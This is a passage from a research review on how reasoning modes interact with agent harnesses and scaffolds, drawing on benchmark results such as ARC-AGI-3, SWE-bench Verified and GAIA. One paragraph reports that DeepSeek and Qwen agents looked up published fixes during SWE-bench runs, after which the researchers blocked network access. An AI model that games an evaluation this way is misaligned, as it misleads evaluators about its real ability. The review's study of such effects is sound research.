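A developer can instead fit the harness to the model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a system that automatically revises a harness for software security tasks. A harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered the success rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 12.2 points but raised that of Gemma-4-31B by 24.5. Gemma's own custom harness raised it by 32.2 points, so about three quarters of that gain came from general improvements to the harness rather than from matching it to Gemma.

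Differences between harnesses are not always so large. *Finding the Right Fit* also cites *The Scaffold Effect*, in which the choice of harness changed success rates only slightly but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. It also cites Harness-Bench, which found that weaker models were more sensitive to the harness. The near-total collapses that Lee and colleagues observed came from fine-tuning a small model on one harness, so they may be weak evidence about leading commercial models.

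None of these harness studies reports results with thinking both on and off, which is a larger gap in the evidence. The studies show that a mismatch can cause a large loss, but not that the loss is larger for reasoning models than for ordinary ones.

### Losing the reasoning between steps

Discarded reasoning is a mismatch that affects reasoning models in particular, because only they have a trace to lose. Imagine an agent trying to find out why a web page loads slowly. Its first trace lists three suspects: the database, the images and a script. It tests the database and finds nothing wrong. What happens next depends on how the scaffold handles reasoning:

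- If the model reasons only at the start, it has its list but must act on the test result without further thought. A result that fits none of the suspects can't easily change the plan.
- If the model reasons at every step but the scaffold deletes each trace, it can see the test and its result but not the list. It has to work out the suspects again and may arrive at different ones.
- If the scaffold keeps the traces, the model can cross the database off its list and test the images.

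Deleting the traces also makes the agent reason more. Suppose working out the state of a task from scratch takes 2,000 tokens, and updating it with one new result takes 200. Over 20 steps, a model that starts afresh each time writes 40,000 tokens of reasoning, while one that keeps its traces writes 2,000 + 19 × 200 = 5,800. An observer could easily mistake the extra reasoning for overthinking.

The gains that *The MiniMax-M2 Series* and *DeepTool* report from keeping reasoning traces support this view. MiniMax built its model around keeping traces, so its test is good evidence that a mismatch does harm but weak evidence that long traces help models in general. The gains also suggest that dilution is not the whole explanation, because keeping traces lengthens the context and should have lowered the scores if only length mattered.

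### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. According to these results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one in November 2026.

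The adaptation concerned memory, not hints about the games or extra tools. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the 100% run used a provider adapter. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features designed by the model's developer. These include keeping hidden reasoning between requests and summarizing a conversation when it grows too long (compaction). In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects.

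OpenAI had argued for these two features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness then deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model still had its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens.

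OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. The company was also testing its own model, but the foundation has since run both harnesses itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
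| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap is 61.5 points even with reasoning effort set to "none", when the model should have little or no hidden reasoning to lose. Deleted reasoning traces therefore can't explain the whole gap. How the adapter preserves the rest of the conversation must also matter a great deal, and preserving it could help an ordinary model just as much.

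For the same model on the same games, moving from no reasoning to low effort halved the score in the standard harness but raised it slightly with the adapter. A plausible reason is that a model without hidden reasoning works through the game in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that work would move into a trace that the harness discards. Nobody has tested this explanation, and ARC Prize bases its scores on single runs. At medium effort and above, more thinking raised the score even in the standard harness, perhaps because the model could reason enough to work out the game again at each step.

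The comparison shows that the way a harness handles memory can lower a leading reasoning model's score by about 30 points. It can't show whether scaffolds harm reasoning models, because both harnesses are scaffolds and a model can't play the games without one. With the adapter, every score is close to 100%, which leaves almost no room for thinking to help or hurt.

Which score is fairer depends on what the benchmark is for. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize answered OpenAI by defending a standardized setup without provider-specific settings, so that all models face the same conditions. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models, and the adapter is more useful for estimating how a model will perform in its developer's own products.

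### What would count against the view

A defender of the mismatch view can reconcile it with almost any result. If training in the scaffold removes the drop in performance, the defender can say that the model and scaffold were mismatched, and if the drop remains, that the training was too short. The defender can also count a tight output limit that cuts off a trace, or an awkward format for tool calls, as a mismatch. The view is testable only if its defenders specify the mismatch before anyone sees the scores.

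*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* offers one way to measure the mismatch. For coding agents, where the best possible policy is unknown, it uses a stronger model as a stand-in and estimates the score by comparing the agent's choices of action with that model's. The estimates ranked five harnesses in the same order as their accuracy on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark. If a model showed little mismatch by such a measure and still did much worse in the harness than outside it, that would be strong evidence against the view.

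It would also count against this view if thinking still lowered accuracy after equal training. An experimenter could train one model in a single scaffold with thinking on and with thinking off, keep all its traces, and continue until neither score improved. If the view is right, thinking would then lower accuracy only if it also did so outside the scaffold. The comparison by Yu and colleagues comes closest to this experiment, but it used two different starting models, and they describe the outcome inconsistently.

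Discarded traces might explain why a little thinking hurt Claude Sonnet 5 on command-line tasks in the tests by Sun and colleagues, but not why the model also did worse on mathematics without tools.

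## The view that reasoning and scaffolds add to each other

According to the additive view, a model with both reasoning and a scaffold should usually do better than a model with only one, and reasoning models have no general problem with scaffolds. Thinking helps a model make better use of what it already knows, while a scaffold lets it look up facts, run code, check answers and store results, and neither can fully replace the other.

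The weaker version of this view is that combining reasoning with a scaffold gives the best score. If so, claims 1 and 2 are false, but the scaffold may still help less with thinking on than with it off. The stronger version is that the two gains add up fully, making the interaction zero, or reinforce each other, making it positive. Much of the evidence supports only the weaker version.

*Compositional Investigation*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, gives a simple example from software repair. Its agents worked in a tool loop to gather evidence about a fault in a group of connected services, find its cause and patch the code. The model grok-4-1-fast fixed all five incidents with reasoning and only one without it. Most failures without reasoning were runs that never finished. Dhatri C and Yashwanth argue that reasoning lets an agent settle on a partial conclusion and move to the next step. Here,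 reasoning seems to have prevented the stalling that the overthinking view says it causes. However, five incidents is a very small sample, and the study did not test the model outside the loop, so the interaction between reasoning and the loop cannot be calculated.

### A team built from one small model

The best evidence for the stronger version is *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?* (Żywot, Chen and de Rijke, 2026), from the University of Amsterdam. It tests a team of agents that all run on Qwen3-8B. A planner reads the question and either answers it or hands a subtask to a sub-agent, which can search the web, write code or read an attached file. The experimenters can turn thinking on for the planner, the sub-agents or both.

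The table shows how many points the team added to or took from the accuracy of Qwen3-8B working alone:

| Benchmark | Questions | Thinking off | Planner thinking | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | −2.5 | +8.6 | +11.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | +1.7 | +18.3 | +16.6 |
| GAIA | 165 | +7.9 | +14.5 | +6.6 |

On two more benchmarks, MuSiQue (questions that require facts from several documents) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions), the interaction was about +1 point. All five interactions are positive, contrary to claim 3. The AIME interaction amounts to ten problems, so much of it could be due to chance.

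Better use of the scaffold's tools can't explain why thinking helped on AIME, because the team made no tool calls there once its planner could think. On GPQA-Diamond, its tool calls fell from 72 to 5.

Żywot and colleagues also removed one component at a time from the team with the thinking planner. On AIME, the full team scored 55.0%. It did slightly better without the coding agent (60.0%) or the web searcher (58.3%). Without what they call structured memory, it scored 36.7%, the same as the model alone with thinking on. On GPQA-Diamond, removing the memory also took away nearly all of the team's advantage.

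Structured memory gives the planner a fresh prompt at each turn instead of the whole conversation. The prompt contains the question, the plan the model wrote in its first call and a short record of the steps so far. On AIME there were no tool calls to record, so the memory held little besides the plan. The advantage there probably comes from letting the model think about a problem in one call and answer it in another, which involves little collaboration.

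It may also depend on a weak baseline. The 4-billion-parameter instruction model in the study by Yu and colleagues averaged about 55% on the same two AIME contests without tools or long internal reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model should not have needed a team to reach that score. Something may have held back its runs without the team, such as a limit on output length. If so, a second call would help mainly by letting the model write more.

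The GAIA results are better evidence that thinking and tools reinforce each other. The team raised the score nearly twice as much with the planner thinking as with thinking off. Its score also depended on the tools. Removing the web searcher lowered it from 23.0% to 13.3%, and removing the file reader lowered it to 16.4%, while removing the memory lowered it by only about one point.

The result also depends on the kind of scaffold. When Qwen3-8B called the tools directly, without a team, the interactions were close to zero. With the same setup, Qwen3-32B had an interaction of −6.6 points on AIME, or four problems. These results fit a view in which the effects of reasoning and scaffolds simply add better than one in which they reinforce each other.

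### Why thinking helps the planner most

The planner decides how to divide the task, which tool to use and when to stop, and a mistake in any of these can waste all the work that follows. A sub-agent needs less reasoning because it answers a short, well-defined request in a single call.

One GAIA question asks what a character says in an online video. With thinking off, the planner called a video tool that didn't exist, got nothing back, and repeated the call until it reached the 15-turn limit. With thinking on, it recognized that it had no such tool and found the line with one web search. Another question asks which vendor in a spreadsheet has the lowest ratio of revenue to rent. The planner had the file read in both runs, but it planned the division beforehand and got the answer only with thinking on.

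Thinking also added less time in the planner than in the sub-agents. In the planner, it roughly halved the number of turns and tool calls, so the average time per question rose by only 0.6 seconds. In the sub-agents, it added a reasoning trace to every request without reducing the number of requests, and the time rose by 6.1 seconds.

Thinking also caused some failures. In one case the planner did a calculation in its trace, never ran the code that would have done it correctly, and gave a wrong answer. In another, it searched for confirmation of a strong guess about part of the question instead of searching for the answer. It also dismissed an online document as inaccessible without trying to open it. Żywot and colleagues call the common problem "over-deliberation", and the overthinking view predicts these errors. But the team in this study still gained more when its planner was thinking,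 so overthinking can explain individual failures without making thinking harmful on average.

### The January version

An earlier version of the study, from January 2026, gave a less favorable picture. It used a different team design, tested five Qwen3 models on GAIA alone, and concluded that thinking in every role often lowered accuracy. Its scores, in percent, allow the same calculation:

| Model | Alone, thinking off | Alone, thinking on | Team, thinking off | Team, all thinking | Interaction |
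|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 6.1 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 9.1 | −7.3 |
| 4B-Instruct | 9.7 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 15.8 | −1.8 |
| 8B | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 16.4 | +6.1 |
| 14B | 7.3 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 20.6 | +1.2 |
| 32B | 9.7 | 12.7 | 25.5 | 23.0 | −5.5 |

Claim 1 is true for three of the five models, but full thinking lowered the team's score by only seven, one and four questions out of 165. Averaged over all five models, full thinking raised the team's score by 0.4 points. There is no support for Claim 2, because with thinking on, the team beat the single model in four cases and tied with it in the other.

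The January version's examples still show how thinking can go wrong. One question was about a book in a museum photograph and the military unit its author joined in 1813. With thinking off, the 32B model identified the author as Carl von Clausewitz and answered after three searches. With thinking on, it fixed on Erik Prince, the founder of the security company Blackwater, searched for his military unit in 1813, and used up its 15 searches without answering.

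The revised version covers more benchmarks, and its tables show no average loss from full thinking. Citing the study as evidence that thinking damages agent teams therefore means relying on an earlier result that the later data don't support.

### Medical questions

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) state the additive view most directly, in *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*. They tested models on 862 difficult multiple-choice questions from eight medical datasets and concluded that internal reasoning and agent frameworks complement each other. Their best score, 35.1%, came from combining o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with MDAgents, a framework that adapts a team of discussing agents to the complexity of the question. Alone, o3-mini scored 27.8%.

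The other models make the result look less general. The table gives plain averages over the study's nine question sets, which differ by a few tenths of a point from the figures in its text:

| Model | Alone | Step-by-step prompt | MDAgents | MDAgents minus alone | MDAgents minus prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.9% | 19.7% | 17.2% | +6.3 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 26.2% | 24.2% | +6.3 | −2.0 |
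| o1-mini | 25.4% | 28.2% | 26.0% | +0.6 | −2.2 |
| o3-mini | 28.0% | 33.0% | 35.2% | +7.2 | +2.2 |

The first two are ordinary models and the last two are reasoning models. MDAgents helped o3-mini about as much as it helped the ordinary models, which is what simple addition predicts, but it hardly helped o1-mini.

Questions from MMLU-Pro, a general academic test, account for 2.9 of the 7.2 points that o3-mini gained. On these questions, o3-mini scored 15.0% alone, 40.3% with a prompt to reason step by step, and 41.3% with MDAgents. Since the prompt produced nearly the same improvement, little of the gain on this set can be attributed to MDAgents. On the other eight sets, MDAgents raised o3-mini's average by 4.8 points and GPT-4o's by 4.7, while o1-mini's fell by 1.0.

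Compared with the step-by-step prompt, MDAgents improved only o3-mini, the strongest of the four models and the one that should have needed a team of agents least. But o1-mini, also a reasoning model, scored lower with MDAgents than with the step-by-step prompt. The loss seems specific to the framework, because a lighter method in which o1-mini took on several personas raised its score to 29.4%.

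Shao and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the tested models had answered correctly, which probably inflates all the gains over the models alone. The models will have missed some of these questions by bad luck and might get them right on a second attempt with nothing changed. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this selection is partly circular. The selection affects the comparison with the step-by-step prompt less, because both sides of that comparison are new attempts.

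### Puzzles with a rule checker

The scaffold in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) gives the model reliable feedback, which thinking can't provide. Waugh tested models on logic puzzles such as Sudoku in two ways. In the direct test, the model had to give all its moves in one response. In the loop, it could make a move, have a program check the board and learn which rule it had broken, then continue or start again. The median attempt took 29 turns.

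Claude Opus 4.6's results fit the idea that a scaffold helps a reasoning model less. With thinking off, it attempted 30 puzzles both ways, solving none in the direct test and 30% in the loop. With thinking on, it solved 28.6% of 84 puzzles in the direct test and 33.3% in the loop. The loop still helped with thinking on, but by 4.8 percentage points instead of 30.

GPT-5.2 showed the reverse:

| GPT-5.2's reasoning effort | Direct test | Loop |
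|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Low | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| Medium | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| High | 20.7% | 36.7% |
| Extra high | 27.0% | 56.0% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 gained nothing from the loop. At the highest reasoning effort, the loop raised its score by 35.7 points, from 20.2% to 56.0%, on the 84 puzzles it attempted both ways. To benefit from the loop, a model presumably has to work out what a broken rule implies for the rest of the board. Opus 4.6 could apparently do this in its visible responses, while GPT-5.2 could not. Only some models benefit most from iteration when they lack internal reasoning, though the study is sometimes summarized as showing this for models in general.

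Both results are rough. Waugh ran each test once, the 4.8-point gain amounts to four puzzles, and the direct and loop scores in the table come from sets of different sizes. With thinking on, half of Opus 4.6's loop runs on the original 30 puzzles ended in a timeout or similar error, as did 31.2% of those on the added puzzles. Long thinking makes timeouts more likely, so the small gain may partly reflect the servers' time limits.

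### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when a score is already so high that little room remains for improvement. Suppose a model working alone has accuracy $p$, and a scaffold corrects a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $b$ of its right ones. The scaffold then changes accuracy by

$$\Delta(p) = (1-p)f - pb$$

If the scaffold corrects 30% of wrong answers and never spoils a right one, it adds 18 points to a model that scores 40% and 3 points to one that scores 90%. The benefit shrinks toward zero but can't become negative. If the scaffold also spoils 10% of right answers, it adds 14 points at 40% and takes away 6 at 90%. The change from gain to loss comes at

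$$p^* = \frac{f}{f+b}$$

which is 75% in this example. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves this threshold for rounds of discussion between agents, assuming that the two rates don't depend on how many of the other agents are right.

The same formula gives the interaction. If thinking raises accuracy from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and leaves $f$ and $b$ unchanged, then

$$I = \Delta(p_1) - \Delta(p_0) = -(f+b)(p_1-p_0)$$

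With the rates above, raising accuracy from 40% to 90% gives an interaction of −20 points. Claim 3 is true even though the scaffold treats both models identically. Claim 2 is also true, because the scaffold lowers the better model's score. This can happen without any conflict with learned reasoning, diluted attention or too little acting. The stress test in the Hotelling study did the most harm to answers that were already good, which fits this account as well as it fits Singh's.

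We should therefore expect a negative interaction whenever thinking helps and the scaffold affects both kinds of answers. An explanation based on reasoning itself has to account for a larger drop than this. A positive interaction, like those in the Amsterdam study, means that thinking changed the rates, for example by helping the planner find more errors to correct.

A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain Claude Opus 4.6's puzzle scores, because with thinking on it still failed more than 70% of the puzzles in the direct test. If the loop had corrected 30% of those failures, the same share as with thinking off, it would have added about 21 points instead of 4.8. Perhaps the loop mostly solved puzzles that thinking could also solve, in which case combining the two would add little. The timeouts could also explain part of the difference.

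### Capability saturation

The largest study of fading gains is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), in which Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with teams. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, each as one agent and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations. They found that teams tend to help when a single agent scores below about 45% and to hurt when it scores above that, a pattern they call capability saturation. A journal version appeared in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

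By the formula above, a threshold of 45% would mean that a team spoils right answers at a slightly higher rate than it corrects wrong ones. This is plausible when the team has the same total budget as the single agent, as it did here, because messages between agents use up tokens that could have gone to the task.

On a financial analysis benchmark, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, which involves crafting Minecraft objects, a single agent scored 56.8% and the best team scored 34.6%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed a separate agent.

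These two benchmarks fit the threshold, but they also differ in how easily the work divides. With only six benchmarks, it's hard to separate the effect of a high baseline from the effect of steps that must be done in order. A benchmark of office tasks is an exception to the threshold, since one kind of team raised the average score on it from 62.9% to 66.4%.

The threshold is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues calculate it from two regression coefficients. The first, for the effect of adding agents, is 0.040, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. The second, for how that effect changes with the single agent's score, is −0.236, and it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The single agent's score remains a significant predictor on its own, but its coefficient is positive, which means that teams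 score higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher. Kim and colleagues take this predictor's significance as confirmation of saturation, but it doesn't show that a team's benefit shrinks as the single agent's score rises.

Plotting a gain against the baseline used to calculate it creates a further problem, as it did when Singh correlated losses with baseline scores, because luck in the baseline distorts the gain as well. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove how large this error is. Let $\beta$ be the true slope of the gain against ability, and $\lambda$ the share of the variation in baselines that reflects real differences. The measured slope approaches

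$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda)$$

If ability has no effect on the gain ($\beta = 0$) and a fifth of the variation is noise, the slope is still −0.2. An experimenter can avoid this by measuring each model's ability on separate tasks.

Yang and Shi did so in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. They compared a single agent with a team made up of a planner that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. The closed models all ran with high reasoning settings. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task that passed their technical checks, and tied in the other. It lost a weighted average of 28 points. In the two combinations where a team should have helped, because the single agent scored clearly below 45%, the team lost 13 and 22 points. The slope against ability was −0.41, but its confidence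 interval ran from −1.51 to 0.68, so it could be steeply negative, flat or positive.

These are the largest losses from a scaffold in any study that bears on the additive view, and they happened to models that were thinking hard. They count against any claim that more scaffolding always helps a reasoning model. They don't show that reasoning made the models vulnerable to such losses, because neither Yang and Shi nor Kim and colleagues ran the same comparison with thinking off. The single agents already worked in a tool loop, so both studies tested the effect of adding a team to an existing scaffold.

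The team in the customer-service study also had a basic defect. Its planner was not given the descriptions of the database agent's tools. Only about a quarter of the planner's orders to change the database went through exactly as written, and some named tools that did not exist. In a small trial, giving the planner those descriptions raised the share to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the main experiment with the fix. A better-built team might have lost much less.

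## Does the effect survive reruns and fair baselines?

Four of the five views explain why a reasoning model might lose accuracy in a scaffold, but a lower score can also come from chance or from an unequal test. A rerun can reveal chance, but an unequal test is harder to spot. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison of five coding harnesses on one model, whose scores spanned 27 points. One of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a full one. The adapter can therefore affect the score more than the choice of harness does.

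### Swapping harnesses and rerunning them

Liu and Han compared the differences between harnesses with the differences between reruns. They ran seven models, all with thinking on, in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never shortens the conversation. The other two add tools for reading and editing files, long system prompts and automatic summaries of long conversations. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code sent about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sent about 800.

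The tasks were software issues from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, which annotators expected to take a person at least an hour. Four models also attempted the other 447. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the agents' network access.

The table gives the number of hard tasks solved, with reruns after the commas. Two of the Qwen3.8-27B runs lost one or two tasks to technical faults.

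| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19, 20 | 17, 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

Each harness did best on two models, and two harnesses tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over the seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points, and the confidence intervals exclude an average difference above 5 points. On the larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

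This result is some evidence against the dilution view and a broad version of the conflict view. Claude Code sent about twenty times as much standing text as mini-SWE-agent, but models that were thinking did equally well with both. However, mini-SWE-agent is also a scaffold, so this experiment can't show whether both harnesses lowered accuracy by the same amount compared with no scaffold.

Liu and Han also counted how many tasks switched between pass and fail. On the hard tasks, swapping the harness changed 13% of outcomes at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. Swapping the model changed 26%. The agents edited nearly the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun.

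If each harness suited certain tasks, it should win on the same tasks when they are rerun. For the two Qwen models, Liu and Han looked at 12 cases in which a pair of harnesses got different results on a task in both runs. The same harness won both times in 5 cases and the winner changed in 7, about what chance would give.

A single run can easily suggest an effect that isn't there. In the first run, HY4-Preview solved five more hard tasks with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, but in the second it solved 24 with each of the three harnesses. Even on the larger set, results changed between runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores with the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second it scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

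Some differences held up. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks over two runs, but by less than 2 points on the larger set. The mismatch view predicts such reversals. But it also suggests that a model should do best in its developer's harness, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness, no more than in its first run in Claude Code.

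The harness affected cost more clearly. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and the extra spending did not detectably improve accuracy.

### Thinking on and off in three harnesses

None of those comparisons varies thinking. In an appendix, Liu and Han report a test that does, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hard tasks. They switched thinking off on the server, so the change was identical for all three harnesses, and ran each setting twice:

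| Harness | Thinking on | Thinking off | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 31.1% | 20.0% | +11.1 |
| Claude Code | 23.3% | 25.6% | −2.2 |
| OpenCode | 14.8% | 18.2% | −3.4 |

If mini-SWE-agent stands in for the condition without a scaffold, Claude Code's interaction with thinking is

$$I = (23.3 - 31.1) - (25.6 - 20.0) \approx -13 \text{ points}$$

This is the pattern that claim 3 describes. The larger harness helped the model with thinking off and hurt it with thinking on. If the 90 trials in each cell were independent, the standard error would be

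$$\sqrt{\frac{0.311 \cdot 0.689 + 0.200 \cdot 0.800 + 0.233 \cdot 0.767 + 0.256 \cdot 0.744}{90}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 points, which puts the interaction 1.5 standard errors from zero.

However, the trials weren't independent, because every cell used the same 45 tasks. Comparing each task with itself across cells removes differences in difficulty. Based on how many tasks improved and how many got worse, the standard error of such a paired comparison would be roughly 6 to 9 points. That would put the interaction 1.4 to 2.3 standard errors from zero, so it may be real, but a rerun could easily shrink it.

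OpenCode's interaction is similar, at about −14 points, but it adds little independent support because both calculations use the same mini-SWE-agent results. A lucky score there with thinking on would inflate both. OpenCode also ran without its search program in this test. With the program installed and thinking on, the same model solved 22 of 90 trials, compared with 15 of 88 without it.

The evidence for claim 1, that thinking hurts inside a scaffold, is much weaker. In both Claude Code and OpenCode, seven tasks went better with thinking off and five went worse, a split that could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that thinking helps in mini-SWE-agent, where ten tasks went better with thinking on and two went worse (p = 0.04).

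In the larger harnesses, the model may have made up for the lack of thinking by taking more steps. With thinking off, the median number of steps rose from 103.5 to 126 in Claude Code and from 56 to 78.5 in OpenCode, but fell from 106.5 to 98 in mini-SWE-agent. The median amount of text output fell by only 12% in Claude Code and 18% in mini-SWE-agent, and it rose by 14% in OpenCode. If the extra steps replaced some of the internal reasoning, thinking and the larger harnesses would overlap without interfering with each other. Liu and Han did not test whether this happened.

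HY4-Preview gave the opposite result in Claude Code. It solved 23 of the 45 tasks with thinking on and 18 with thinking off, a drop of 11 points. Each setting had only one run, and nine tasks were solved only with thinking on while four were solved only with it off (p = 0.27). A five-task gap between harnesses also disappeared when Liu and Han reran this model.

A third model, Claude Opus 5, showed almost no effect. It solved 34 hard tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code that left thinking off by default, and 35 or 36 in each of three runs of the newer release with thinking on. The old release cost less than half as much per trial. The two releases differ in more than thinking, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it gives no sign that thinking lowered the model's accuracy in the harness.

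### Responses cut off in mid-reasoning

OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B is real by the rerun standard, and long reasoning plays a part in it. OpenCode limited each response to 32,000 output tokens, which cut the model off mid-reasoning in 38 of its 447 trials on the larger set. Those 38 trials passed 7.9% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the rest.

In 34 trials, the cut-off response was also the last, because OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue. All but one of those trials failed, and in 32 the agent hadn't changed any files. The limit stopped the model before it could act, but someone reading the logs might diagnose overthinking, since the model reasoned at length and then did nothing.

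Claude Code, by contrast, almost always prompted the model to continue when the limit cut off a response. The limit cut off responses in 52 of its trials, and 69% of those trials passed, compared with 79% of trials without a cut. Long traces were therefore associated with somewhat lower success even when the model was usually prompted to continue, perhaps because harder tasks led to longer reasoning.

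Adding Claude Code's resume prompt to OpenCode had no detectable benefit. Liu and Han reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed in this way, twice with the prompt and twice without. The average pass rate was 63.4% with the prompt and 58.5% without it. Six tasks improved, two got worse and 33 stayed the same.

The 58.5% is the more surprising figure, because OpenCode had failed all of these tasks the first time and solved more than half of the trials just by trying again. Whether a response hit the limit varied from run to run, and the prompt was used in only 15% of the new trials that had it. Without an unmodified rerun for comparison, the whole recovery would have seemed to come from the prompt.

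Raising the limit to 131,000 tokens helped more, though still not conclusively. On 73 affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials (p = 0.076). If the 33 trials that failed after a final cut had passed at the rerun rate of 58.5%, OpenCode would have solved about 19 more tasks. That would recover roughly 4 points, or half of its deficit, and leave the other half unexplained.

### Leaderboard comparisons of reasoning effort

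The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* is the usual source for the claim that more reasoning hurts agents. According to its abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 of 36 comparisons behind this statement include ties. For the three Claude models, "high" effort meant 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which is little by current standards.

Several of its benchmarks are also small, with 33 to 50 tasks. If a rerun with the same settings changes about 13% of outcomes, as in the coding study, six or seven outcomes would change on a 50-task benchmark. Many of the 36 comparisons could therefore reverse by chance.

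The leaderboard's logs also show that some tests were unfair. AssistantBench's instructions told agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models put an explanation in the answer field and lost points. Conflicting instructions like these could lower any model's score, whether or not it was trained to reason.

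Sun and colleagues provide newer data on the same question. In the seven models they tested with thinking off, switching to the highest thinking effort raised scores by an average of 52 points on the mathematics problems of AIME 2026 but only 10 points on Terminal-Bench, where the models worked in an agent scaffold. Because the tasks also differ, we can't tell from this comparison whether the scaffold cancelled most of the benefit or thinking simply helps more with competition mathematics than with operating a computer.

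They also found that models often fail tasks at higher effort that they solved at a lower setting. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed. Those 13 changes are 15% of the 89 outcomes, about as many as a rerun changed in the coding study. In a separate check with four runs per task, such reversals happened about as often as expected by chance. The lost tasks are therefore not evidence that extra thinking made the model worse at solving them.

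Some recent gains from higher effort are too large to dismiss in this way. In *CoworkerBench*, the improvements for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the harder version of *ScrambleToolBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 2 of 20 episodes at low effort and 18 of 20 at high effort.

At least one recent loss also fits the overthinking view. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested six models as members of a team. High effort raised five models' overall scores by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7 points.

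Kimi's loss was largest on tasks that required it to notice a problem nobody had assigned to it. On 28 such tasks that it could solve alone at both effort settings, its pass rate fell from 52% at default effort to 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more text but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It also read less of the shared workspace, which contained the problem, and missed information it needed. But the other five models improved overall in the same test, so this is poor evidence for a general rule about reasoning models.

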